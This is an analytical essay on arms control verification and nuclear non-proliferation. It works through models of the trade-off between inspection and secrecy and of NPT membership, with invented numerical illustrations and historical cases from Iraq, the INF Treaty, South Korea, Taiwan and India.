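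The deal holds only if cheating doesn't pay, which requires that

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].

The symbols mean the following:

- δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the inspecting state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, or what the two states together gain from the deal compared with what they would have if it collapsed. (It has nothing to do with S(in) and S(out) in the inequality for joining.)
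- k is the cost of one period of arming.
- W is what the arming state could expect once it had the new weapons.
- V is what it could expect if it were caught and punished.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the gain from new weapons multiplied by the chance of getting them in time, minus the cost of trying. The left side is the loss that the inspecting state can threaten. The inspecting state can offer the other state at most the whole surplus as a reward, because if it offered more, it would do better to break the deal itself. A state that cheats loses the reward if it succeeds in arming, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and the inspecting state detects the attempt.

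As an illustration with invented numbers, let δ = 0.95, k = 0.1, S = 2 and W − V = 5. If a period of secret arming has a 10% chance of success, the temptation is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.375. The threatened loss is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2, or 0.19 + 1.71τ. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once τ, the chance of detection, reaches about 11%. The cheat runs this risk again in every period, so even a low τ can deter. If the chance of success is 30%, the temptation rises to 1.325 while the threatened loss is 0.57 + 1.33τ, so τ must reach about 57%. If inspectors can reach only 50% before they start to learn too much, a deal is still possible with the slower state, whose chance of success is 10%, but not with the faster one.

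A second condition determines how much is too much. While its inspectors are in the country, the inspecting state may decide to exploit what they have learned, by attacking or by building weapons suited to the weaknesses they found. The inspected state may at any time expel them and arm openly. The deal must leave each side at least as well off as it would be if it broke the deal in this way. In the invented example, the total value to be shared is 1/(1 − δ), or 20. Say that without a deal the inspecting state would get 15 and the other state 3, which leaves the surplus of 2. Inspection could then improve the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict by about 1.6 before the deal with the slower state broke down, but by only about 0.6 before the deal with the faster one did. A state that can arm quickly therefore needs closer monitoring, and a deal with it can survive less exposure. (The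 example leaves out a refinement: exposure also changes S and V, because a state that knows more can punish harder.)

The amount of monitoring needed also depends on what the deal limits. Coe and Vaynman point out that holding a capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none, because a few extra weapons would change the balance of power less than a first one would. In the example, if cheating gained the faster state 3 instead of 5, the required detection rate would fall from 57% to about 14%.

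If inspections revealed nothing useful to a rival, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would learn of any cheating at once and could respond as well as it could have without a deal, so it would risk nothing by trying one. Deals can still fail because the inspecting state can't credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors see. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to let both sides arm and inspect, and find that a trade-off between detecting cheating and exposing secrets that is too severe for either side is enough to prevent a deal.

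The model makes two simplifications that matter when applying it. First, its inspectors sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an innocent state. Real inspectors can raise false alarms, and frequent ones would make compliance less worthwhile. Second, the inspected state recovers its previous level of security as soon as it shuts the inspectors out. In reality, the rival keeps the secrets it has learned, so the model probably understates how much access harms the inspected state's security.

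### Iraq's palaces

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is an extreme case of this trade-off. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. In Coe and Vaynman's view, the United States invaded in 2003 largely to end programmes that were no longer running. Both countries would have been better off with a deal in which Iraq disarmed and proved it.

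Monitoring from outside Iraq could not have provided the proof. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. It also kept the scientists who could restart the work. In the model's terms, λ was high, and τ without inspections was low.

But the inspections that might have settled the matter also threatened Saddam's life. Inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam, so inspectors who questioned its staff about weapons could also learn how he was protected. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him. The CIA placed people in the United Nations inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to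 coordinate with coup plotters.

Much of this evidence comes from the political scientist Gregory Koblentz. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime, and almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Koblentz found no evidence for the common postwar explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have them.

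Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted the inspections and the war would not have happened. The claim about inspections is more plausible than the claim about the war, because a 1998 US law had made removing Saddam official policy, and proof of disarmament might not have satisfied Washington.

### Battleships, bombers and missile silos

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships but failed to limit their armies and air forces. The naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 had no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of one. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought this mattered little.

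Armies and air forces were much harder to watch. Conscription gave a country many trained men who looked like civilians, and a factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have coped with this. Allied officers had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919, and Britain and France thought this had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain would not accept them at home.

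British stocks of war material had run dangerously low by the early 1930s, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspection would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France against a German attack, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if it saw how low British stocks were. Exposure can therefore do harm even when the inspector is a friend. The United States had the more conventional worry that Japanese inspectors would learn about its defences in the Philippines.

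American officials recognised the same problem early in the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA wrote that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal things but would expose more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed that both sides freeze their numbers of strategic missiles and bombers and allow inspections on their territory. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors near American warheads.

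SALT I, the 1972 agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, limited some of the same forces without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's silos and submarines. Satellites could detect the launchers but could not reliably detect the missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the same change differently. In 1962 the Soviet space programme and missile force used the same boosters and launch sites, so a satellite photograph could not show which was which. By 1971 the military missiles stood in silos, the space rockets had grown larger, and American intelligence could easily tell them apart. The paper argues that better satellites had little to do with this. But the satellites improved in the same few years as the two programmes diverged, so comparing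 1964 with 1972 can't show which mattered more. The Soviet Union also had a simpler reason to refuse a freeze in 1964, because it would have been left behind in numbers.

### Two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could not rely on satellites for verification, because the missiles were on mobile launchers and could be moved at night. The first round of talks failed in 1983, and the second, from 1985 to 1987, succeeded. Coe and Vaynman argue that the American and Soviet governments both saw the risks of inspection as severe in the first round and as mild by the end of the second.

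The Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk made both the SS-20, which the INF Treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles looked alike and had the same first stage. Opening every canister would have shown inspectors a great deal about the permitted missile. American engineers therefore designed an X-ray scanner for the factory exit that could tell the two apart by measuring the second stage through the closed canister. The Soviet side stayed wary and later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

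The American government also had to consider opening its own factories to inspection. It had called for inspections "anytime, anywhere", which some officials nicknamed the "Fruit Loops" proposal because Soviet inspectors could have asked to see the Kellogg's plant that made the cereal. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections at all. The final treaty allowed short-notice visits and let inspectors live beside one plant in each country.

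At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him, having come to think that inspections would embarrass the army without changing the balance of power much. Earlier Soviet leaders had also feared that openness would make their own citizens doubt the system. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, conclude that the trade-off between inspection and secrecy depends on what governments believe they need to hide, and that these beliefs can change.

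The contrast between the two rounds is less clear than Coe and Vaynman suggest. They place the "anytime, anywhere" proposal in the first round, but the newspaper article they cite for it dates from March 1987, near the end of the second. The first round broke down when the Soviet delegation walked out over the arrival of new American missiles in Western Europe, not over inspection.

### How far the cases can be trusted

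Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in their three settings (Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. They calculate this share from a standard dataset, adjusted for inflation. The figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. They conclude only that a problem that appeared in all three settings is probably common enough to explain a substantial portion of failures to control arms.

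The case studies provide good evidence that officials worried about exposure when they refused inspections. They can't show that the talks would have succeeded without that worry, because other quarrels were going on at the same time. They also can't show how often that worry decides the outcome, because Coe and Vaynman chose widely differing settings rather than a random sample of negotiations.

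Officials' statements about inspections are also an uncertain guide to what they wanted. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad. A government that dislikes a limit for other reasons can also object that inspections would allow spying. But if the Soviet Union was using spying only as an excuse, it is hard to explain why in 1959 it agreed to on-site inspections in Antarctica, where they posed no threat to its military secrets, while rejecting inspectors at home.

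### Telling weapons from civilian goods

Nearly every military technology has a civilian relative, so the label "dual-use" is little help in judging whether states can control a technology. Vaynman and Volpe instead use two measures. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how differently the military and civilian versions are made, where and how they are deployed, and how fast one can be turned into the other. When distinguishability is low, a state has to look more closely to detect cheating.

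The other measure is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to spread furthest. Someone inspecting a widely used technology is likely to see things unrelated to the agreement, because the technology sits beside other weapons or shares its design with other products. For example, a visit to a civilian drone factory could reveal trade secrets and how many military drones the country could build in a war.

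The dataset covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed character over time and are counted more than once, which brings the total to 29 episodes.

| Military use | How widely used | What the theory expects | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrowly | Few obstacles | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrowly | Close inspection of a limited activity | 6 | Nuclear fuel production |
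| Easy to tell apart | Widely | Monitoring from outside, or restricted visits | 16 | Warships, aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Widely | Almost no agreements | 5 | Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

Nuclear technology shows why states can sometimes accept close inspection. Outsiders need to see inside an enrichment plant because it can serve civilian or military purposes. But nuclear plants usually stand apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors in them learn little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but Vaynman and Volpe found no sign that these officials feared for their country's wider defences. The officials also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, since Moscow would then have less reason to attack.

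By contrast, the purpose of space technology became harder to identify. The first satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could tell fairly easily what Soviet ones were for. During the 1970s satellites took on many more military and commercial tasks, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet side repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration reported that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that the disclosures from inspections could create an unacceptable risk. Two more attempts at an agreement in the 1980s also failed.

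For technologies that are easy to recognise but widely used, states have restricted where inspectors may go. The Korean armistice limited inspectors to named ports of entry, and the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel limited them to certain zones. The 1987 missile treaty ended inspections after a set period, which limited what either side could learn.

The evidence is broad, but Vaynman and Volpe scored both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and only two episodes fall in the group where they expect the fewest obstacles. The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward case because it covers a technology for which they expect almost no agreements, yet most states have joined it. They count it as support for their theory because it has no effective verification. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because either no agreement or an unverified one would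 fit it.

They expect limits on military AI to fail for the same reasons. Inspectors couldn't tell military systems from civilian ones without access to their inner workings, and states would fear giving that access because so many of their other systems would rely on AI. They suggest limiting how states use AI instead of which AI systems they possess, although other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Their data leave out components such as microprocessors, so the findings don't directly test a limit on the chips and data centres used for AI.

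### Political change in the rival state

The prospects for a deal can change even when the technology and the secrets stay the same for years. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, puts more weight on domestic politics. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, using a broad definition that includes the Treaty of Versailles. She argues that agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one state, such as a change of leader or a period of unrest, makes others less sure of its intentions.

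This can happen in two ways. States that used to rely on an informal understanding may want a written agreement as a hedge, usually with light monitoring. States that were sure a rival would cheat may decide that a deal is now worth the risk if it includes intensive monitoring.

A hypothetical example shows why the second kind of deal needs inspectors. Suppose a closely monitored deal is worth 3 to a state if its rival complies and −2 if the rival cheats, after allowing for the secrets lost. A deal without inspections is worth 4 if the rival complies and −6 if it cheats. If the state thinks the chance of compliance is 10%, both deals have a negative expected value. At 50%, the monitored deal has an expected value of 0.5 and the uninspected deal −1, so the state would accept a deal only with inspectors.

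Vaynman uses the 1987 missile treaty as a leading example. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers were trying to interpret Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in Congress. In September 1987, Reagan met with his advisers, who argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Verification topped their list of unsettled issues.

Gorbachev's rise gave Washington a reason to doubt its old view of the Soviet Union and brought in leaders who thought secrecy mattered less. The treaty therefore fits both of Vaynman's explanations, and this one case is not enough to tell which was more important. The two are compatible, since one concerns what a state gives up by allowing monitoring and the other how much it is willing to give up.

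Inspection becomes the obstacle only if governments want an agreement in the first place. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thought the great powers did not want one, because nothing comparable to the Cuban missile crisis had shown them the danger of having none. He adds that monitoring is harder to combine with security when nuclear forces are small. One likely reason is that a rival who learned where a few weapons were might hope to destroy them all.

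### Questions to ask about a site

In the inequality for joining, X is what a state loses by giving inspectors access. An assessor can estimate it by asking, for each place inspectors could enter, what else is kept there, who owns the site, and what a rival could learn from it. The answers vary a great deal, even among the sites in these cases.

| Site | What else is there | Who runs it | What a rival could learn |
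|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian enrichment plant | Usually little outside the nuclear programme | A company or civilian agency | Industrial methods, and how near the state is to a bomb |
| Votkinsk missile plant | Missiles that the treaty allowed | The Soviet state | The design and number of those missiles |
| British arms depots in the 1930s | Reserves for a future war | The armed forces | Shortages and defence plans |
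| Iraqi presidential palace | Saddam and his guards | The regime | How to reach him |

What an agreement bans determines which sites inspectors need to visit. They can check a ban on producing nuclear material by visiting a few large plants, but checking a ban on turning the material into bombs might require entering many military bases, because that work is small, quick and easy to pass off as ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where such testing had reportedly taken place. Access to those bases could have shown the United States where to bomb.

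Ownership matters because a civilian firm in a country with a free press usually has fewer state secrets to lose than an army workshop in a closed country. The firm may still have trade secrets, and chemical companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect theirs during the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The assessor should count only what a rival could learn from an inspection that it doesn't already know from satellites, spies or newspapers, and should also consider who the information would hurt. Akhromeyev's disorganised divisions were an embarrassment to the generals, but knowing the layout of a palace could help someone kill Saddam. Officials who fear embarrassment may describe it as a danger to the whole country, so the estimate shouldn't come only from the people who run the site.

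Whether inspection is worth the exposure also depends on who inspects. An international agency can, in principle, report whether a state is complying and keep everything else secret. For this to work, both sides have to believe that the agency will report cheating and that neither side can plant spies in it. A state with powerful enemies has reason to worry about spies, since the United States used UN weapons inspections to spy on Iraq in the 1990s. Managed access, which the Additional Protocol allows, lets a state shield sensitive information during a visit and can reduce the exposure further. If a treaty lets a rival choose where and when to inspect, the assessor should estimate the exposure from the most damaging visit the treaty allows.

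## Counting the price of staying out

In the inequality for joining, the inducements (I) and the penalty for refusing (P) depend mainly on other governments. The treaty text is a poor guide to either. Most states joined the NPT on its published terms, but some also had a defence guarantee or a reactor sale at stake, and the few that refused have faced trade restrictions for decades.

### Verdier's model of the treaty

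Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, explains these differences in terms of price. He models the NPT as a contract that the nuclear powers offer to all other states. Each of those states has one local rival, and each pair is in a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does better by arming whatever its rival does, though both would be better off if neither armed. A state that arms alone gets z − c, where z is the intensity of the rivalry and c is the cost of building the weapons. Its unarmed rival gets −z. Each state gets −c if both arm and 0 if neither does.

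The nuclear powers, as sponsors of the treaty, offer an inducement a for joining and threaten a sanction d for refusing. A state that joins and keeps its promise gives up z − c and avoids d, so it joins if

a ≥ z − c − d.

In the terms used earlier, a is I, d is P, and z − c is the lost option minus what the weapons would have cost. Verdier does not count access or lost authority, so a state with secrets to protect will give up more than these terms show.

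To illustrate with invented numbers, let c = 4 and d = 2. A state with z = 5 needs an inducement of −1, so the treaty's ordinary terms are enough, and it would join even if membership cost it a little more. A state with z = 9 needs 3, which the sponsors may have to offer in a separate deal, such as military aid or a promise of protection. A state with z = 20 needs 14. If its restraint is worth less than that to the sponsors, they leave it out and impose the sanction.

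Because a treaty gives every member the same terms, the sponsors don't just write a more generous one. Suppose forty states are like the first and one is like the second. A treaty generous enough for all of them would pay 3 to each, or 123 in total, even though forty would have joined for nothing. A separate deal with the last state would cost 3 plus the cost of negotiating it. Negotiating separately with every state would also be expensive, so the cheapest arrangement is a modest treaty for most states and private deals with some of the others.

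In Verdier's payoffs, arming gains a state z − c whether or not its rival arms, so the state needs the same inducement to join whether or not its rival joins.

The sponsors must also make sure that members prefer complying to cheating. Let q be the chance that a cheat escapes detection and s the penalty if it is caught. A cheat keeps the inducement only if it escapes, so a member complies if

a ≥ (z − c)/(1 − q) − s.

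The table continues the example, with an even chance of detection.

| Intensity of rivalry (z) | Inducement needed to join | Penalty needed to prevent cheating | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 2 | Joins on the treaty's terms |
| 9 | 3 | 7 | Joins with a separate deal |
| 20 | 14 | 18 | Left out if 14 is more than its restraint is worth |

If monitoring is weaker and four cheats in five escape, the penalty needed to deter the middle state from cheating rises from 7 to 22. A harsher sanction for refusing to join also makes cheating harder to prevent. If this sanction, d, rises from 2 to 4, the middle state will join for 1 instead of 3, but it then has less to lose by cheating, so the penalty must rise from 7 to 9. A government with a dangerous rival should therefore expect any generous offer to come with strict policing.

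### What the membership records show

Verdier tested the model on the dates when countries ratified the NPT. He left out the five recognised nuclear powers and estimated how circumstances affected the rate at which countries that had not yet ratified did so. His preferred version covers 157 countries, 151 of which ratified. A country in a long-running rivalry (at least six military disputes in twenty years) ratified at a rate 41% lower than a similar country without one. A formal defence guarantee from a superpower raised the rate by 71%. Richer and more populous countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, were slower to join. Countries also seem to have joined somewhat faster when their neighbours had, though the evidence for this is weak.

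The penalty for refusing is harder to measure, so Verdier compared periods. From 1977 to 1991 the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet, its members disagreed about what to sell, and outsiders could buy more freely. Countries ratified at about half the rate of the years before and after. He takes this as evidence that weaker sanctions and monitoring discouraged joining. But other changes also came in 1991, including the end of the Cold War and of several local conflicts, and comparing periods can't separate these causes.

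The result for guarantees became statistically significant only when Verdier treated the Rio Pact, the American-led defence treaty for the Americas, as an exception. Its members ratified the NPT more slowly than other countries, and he had no ready explanation. Perhaps this was because the Treaty of Tlatelolco already gave many of them a way to renounce nuclear weapons. NATO is two decades older than the NPT, so most American allies did not receive their guarantee in return for signing. The risk of losing that protection may have influenced them more than the offer of it.

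### Why two rivals enforced the same rule

Verdier treats the sponsors as a single actor, although the two most important, the United States and the Soviet Union, were enemies. Even so, the Soviet Union mostly did not offer a better deal to states that the United States punished for refusing the NPT. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explain why. They combine a game-theoretic model with records of how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the treaty, and test the model's predictions on a dataset of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

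They argue that if Washington had let its allies build the bomb, Moscow would have done the same for its own. Kennedy, for example, worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for nuclear weapons. Neither superpower would have gained much military advantage, and both would have lost influence over allies that no longer needed protection. The superpowers therefore did better by jointly opposing the bomb for everyone, including their own allies.

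Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime needed both coercion and consent. Coercion was practical for the superpowers only because most states complied willingly, leaving few to coerce. Those willing states had more reason to comply if they expected someone to stop their neighbours from proliferating. The theory implies that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

This cooperation affected South Africa in 1977, when Soviet intelligence noticed preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari. Moscow told Washington, and American pressure helped stop the test. Gibbons (2021), in *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, adds that the two governments consulted regularly on export rules and safeguards for most of the Cold War.

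Historians have questioned the motives for this cooperation and its reach. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), Leopoldo Nuti attributes it more to the Soviet Union's approach to nuclear parity with the United States and its fear of a West German bomb. He also thinks both governments put wider Cold War aims first when these conflicted with non-proliferation. In *A subtle call to greatness*, Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue that the rivalry gave hold-outs chances to evade pressure, and that American policy became much more effective after the Soviet Union collapsed.

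Pakistan's case supports this objection. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in the late 1970s over its nuclear programme, but needed its help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and supplied military aid until 1990. Collusion may explain why neither superpower sponsored new nuclear states, but states that refused to join did not always face the full penalty. They could often get part of it waived if they were useful to one side in a larger contest.

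### Sanctions as a deterrent

Sanctions look weak against existing weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller counted only three successes in 22 such cases, according to Matthew Fuhrmann's review in *Stopping the Bomb* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's 2018 book of the same name.

Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that counts of successful sanctions miss their main effect, because a government that expects to suffer from sanctions never starts a nuclear weapons programme. In a hypothetical example, twenty governments want nuclear weapons. Fear of sanctions stops fifteen from starting a programme, and sanctions then stop one of the five that start anyway. Counting only the programmes that started gives a success rate of one in five, although sanctions restrained sixteen of the twenty governments.

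Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested whether the threat of American sanctions explains the change, using a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that the threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that required penalties. After that, states that depended heavily on the United States for trade, aid or protection were less likely to begin programmes. Only insulated, inward-looking governments, which sanctions could hurt least, still started them.

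This drop is hard to attribute to sanctions alone because several restraints arrived within a few years of one another. The NPT took effect in 1970, and exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s. Miller found much the same pattern after accounting for NPT membership, but Fuhrmann points out that the treaty could also have strengthened sanctions by making it easier to justify them and gather support.

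Miller also argues that sanctions work better than inducements. Coe doubts this, because an inducement should work whenever it is large enough and depends on restraint. In his view, American offers failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive the benefits whatever they did. Other inducements, such as access to advanced chips in an AI agreement, would fail for the same reason if states expected to receive them anyway. An assessor should therefore exclude from I anything the state would receive without joining.

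A similar correction applies to P. Miller makes the point in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), where he writes that sanctions deter only if a government believes it can avoid them by holding back. Iraq stayed under heavy sanctions after it had dismantled its weapons programmes. The United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 although inspectors had found that it was keeping to its nuclear agreement. (Libya, whose ruler lost power to rebels with NATO support eight years after giving up his programme, raises the separate problem of security guarantees that failed.)

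Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state loses 6 to sanctions while it stays out and that joining would remove only a third of that loss. P is then 2, because the state would still lose the other 4 as a member. If a government is in dispute with the sponsors over human rights, terrorism or territory, most of the pressure on it may have little to do with the treaty.

### South Korea and Taiwan

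Allies are often the easiest states to pressure because they have the most to lose. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn about 20,000 troops. It had signed the NPT in 1968 but not ratified it. It ratified the treaty in April 1975, partly because Canada would not sell it a reactor otherwise.

South Korea continued the programme after ratifying. It also planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. According to Verdier, the United States threatened to stop deliveries of fuel and equipment for an American reactor under construction, and promised to keep its forces in South Korea. Seoul cancelled the French order in early 1976.

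Taiwan had ratified the treaty in 1970, but it lost its seat at the United Nations to Beijing the following year and had reason to doubt that American protection would last. It was developing its own means of separating plutonium. Under American pressure, its government promised in September 1976 to stop, and it dismantled the equipment. But some of the work seems to have resumed later. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States, Washington made Taiwan shut down the research reactor involved.

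Both governments were already bound by the treaty during the disputes of 1975 and 1976, so in Verdier's terms they faced the penalty for cheating more than the penalty for refusing. Miller explains that they gave way, when most proliferators didn't, because they depended heavily on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions, having begun their programmes before Congress made sanctions credible. A state that starts a programme today has already taken the likely sanctions into account.

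South Korea wanted a bomb partly because it feared that American troops would leave, and the promise that they would stay helped persuade it to stop pursuing one. For such an ally, the relationship with its protector accounts for much of I, P and the original reason for wanting the weapon. Its government should assess all three together and expect the whole calculation to change if the protector's commitment changes.

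### American promotion of the regime

Rebecca Davis Gibbons extends the argument about dependence beyond military allies. Her book *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) examines why states accepted the NPT, its indefinite extension in 1995 and the Additional Protocol. She studies one or more of these decisions in each of five countries (Japan, Indonesia, Egypt, South Africa and Cuba) and compares American influence with security, fairness and domestic economic interests as explanations. She concludes that American influence mattered most.

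In this account, the United States had four tools: routine diplomacy, personal appeals by senior leaders, inducements and coercion. The tools it needed depended on how closely a state was tied to the American-led order. Close partners usually agreed after routine diplomacy, while more distant states required inducements or coercion.

Shaw (2022), in *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, singles out Cuba, which had rejected the NPT for more than three decades. In 2002 John Bolton, an American official, claimed without substantiation that Cuba had a biological weapons programme. The United States was then preparing to invade Iraq over such weapons, and Cuba joined the treaty that year, apparently under this threat. North Korea, also under American pressure, announced its withdrawal two months later. Governments facing the same kind of threat can therefore disagree about whether joining the treaty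 or building a bomb would make them safer.

Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981 but has refused an Additional Protocol, which would bring stricter inspections. Gibbons (2021) notes that the United States and its allies mostly require one from countries that buy their nuclear technology, whereas Russia and China seem not to press their customers for one. Egypt has therefore been able to get foreign help for its El Dabaa power station without accepting those inspections. Competition between suppliers reduces the penalty for refusing, so an assessor should ask who else would sell what the sponsors are withholding.

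The case studies show how American officials obtained agreement, but five countries are too few to show how often American influence decided the outcome. Stephen Herzog, reviewing *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, thinks Gibbons defines security too narrowly, as a willingness to join if rivals do. Egypt wanted American military aid and Japan received stronger assurances of defence, so both had security reasons to please Washington. Herzog adds that the book underplays Soviet efforts to bring in Eastern Europe. In *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), Miller suggests the book also understates American coercion. These objections don't overturn the main finding, but they make it harder to treat American influence and security as rival explanations.

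### India's refusal

India is the best-known state to refuse the NPT and later recover much of what it had lost. It took part in the negotiations in the 1960s and wanted the nuclear powers to accept obligations in return for other states' restraint. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, and India could not get a reliable security guarantee from the other nuclear powers. The treaty let China keep its weapons but barred India from having any, and India refused to sign it.

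In May 1974 India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the major exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A 1978 American law barred nuclear exports to countries that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. But President Carter exempted one large shipment of reactor fuel to India in 1980, and France took over the supply a few years later.

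India tested five more devices in May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. The United States cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit, and opposed many international loans to India. Japan suspended new aid. The United States began to waive some of its sanctions within months and lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when it wanted help from India and Pakistan after the 9/11 attacks.

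By then the United States also saw India as a growing market and a counterweight to China. In 2005 the two governments agreed on terms for nuclear trade. India would put 14 of its 22 existing and planned power reactors under permanent safeguards, accept a version of the Additional Protocol, continue its pause in nuclear testing and follow the supplier groups' export rules. It could keep its weapons and bar inspectors from its military plants. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, under heavy American pressure, exempted India from its rule that buyers must have safeguards on all their nuclear facilities.

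India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016. It entered the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, in 2017, and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials, in January 2018. It has not been able to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which admits members only by consensus. China has led the opposition, arguing that new members should belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India can buy from the group's members but has no vote on its rules.

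This history does not show that states generally benefit from refusing to join. Of the four states that have never joined the NPT (India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan), only India has received such an exemption. The United States declined Pakistan's request for similar treatment. India had a large economy, a strategic position that Washington valued and a better export record than Pakistan, whose leading nuclear scientist had sold centrifuge technology abroad. A smaller country could not expect the sponsors to want its cooperation as much.

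The reward also came late. At an arbitrary discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit worth 10 in 2008 was worth only about 1.4 in 1968, when India decided not to sign. In the meantime, India had to develop much of its nuclear technology alone. It planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but had less than 3,000, although isolation was only one reason. Even after the exemption, India was slow to get new foreign reactors, partly because a 2010 law exposed suppliers to liability for accidents.

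Indian governments may still have reasonably refused to sign, judging that the bomb was worth the sanctions even with no prospect of an exemption. Membership would have required India to give up nuclear weapons permanently while China kept them, so the option it would have given up was unusually valuable. Verdier describes India as a state that demanded more than the sponsors would concede. It asked for nuclear disarmament, which would also have undermined the guarantees that kept other states in the treaty.

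The exemption may have led other governments to expect a smaller penalty for refusing to join. In the earlier example, if states come to expect no sanction, d falls from 2 to 0. The state with z = 5 then needs an inducement of 1 instead of −1, so the treaty's ordinary terms are no longer enough for it. But the exemption also brought more of India's reactors under inspection and committed India to stricter export rules. Gibbons (2021) suggests going further by bringing India into a political agreement with the five recognised nuclear powers, because a regime that leaves out such a powerful country may lose legitimacy.

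### Membership under pressure

One can reasonably ask whether a state has consented if it joins because refusing would be worse. Under the Vienna Convention of 1969, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter. The governments that drafted the convention condemned economic and political pressure in a separate declaration, but did not make such pressure a ground for voiding a treaty. Threatening to withhold reactor fuel would therefore not invalidate South Korea's obligations, though some South Koreans might still have thought the threat unfair.

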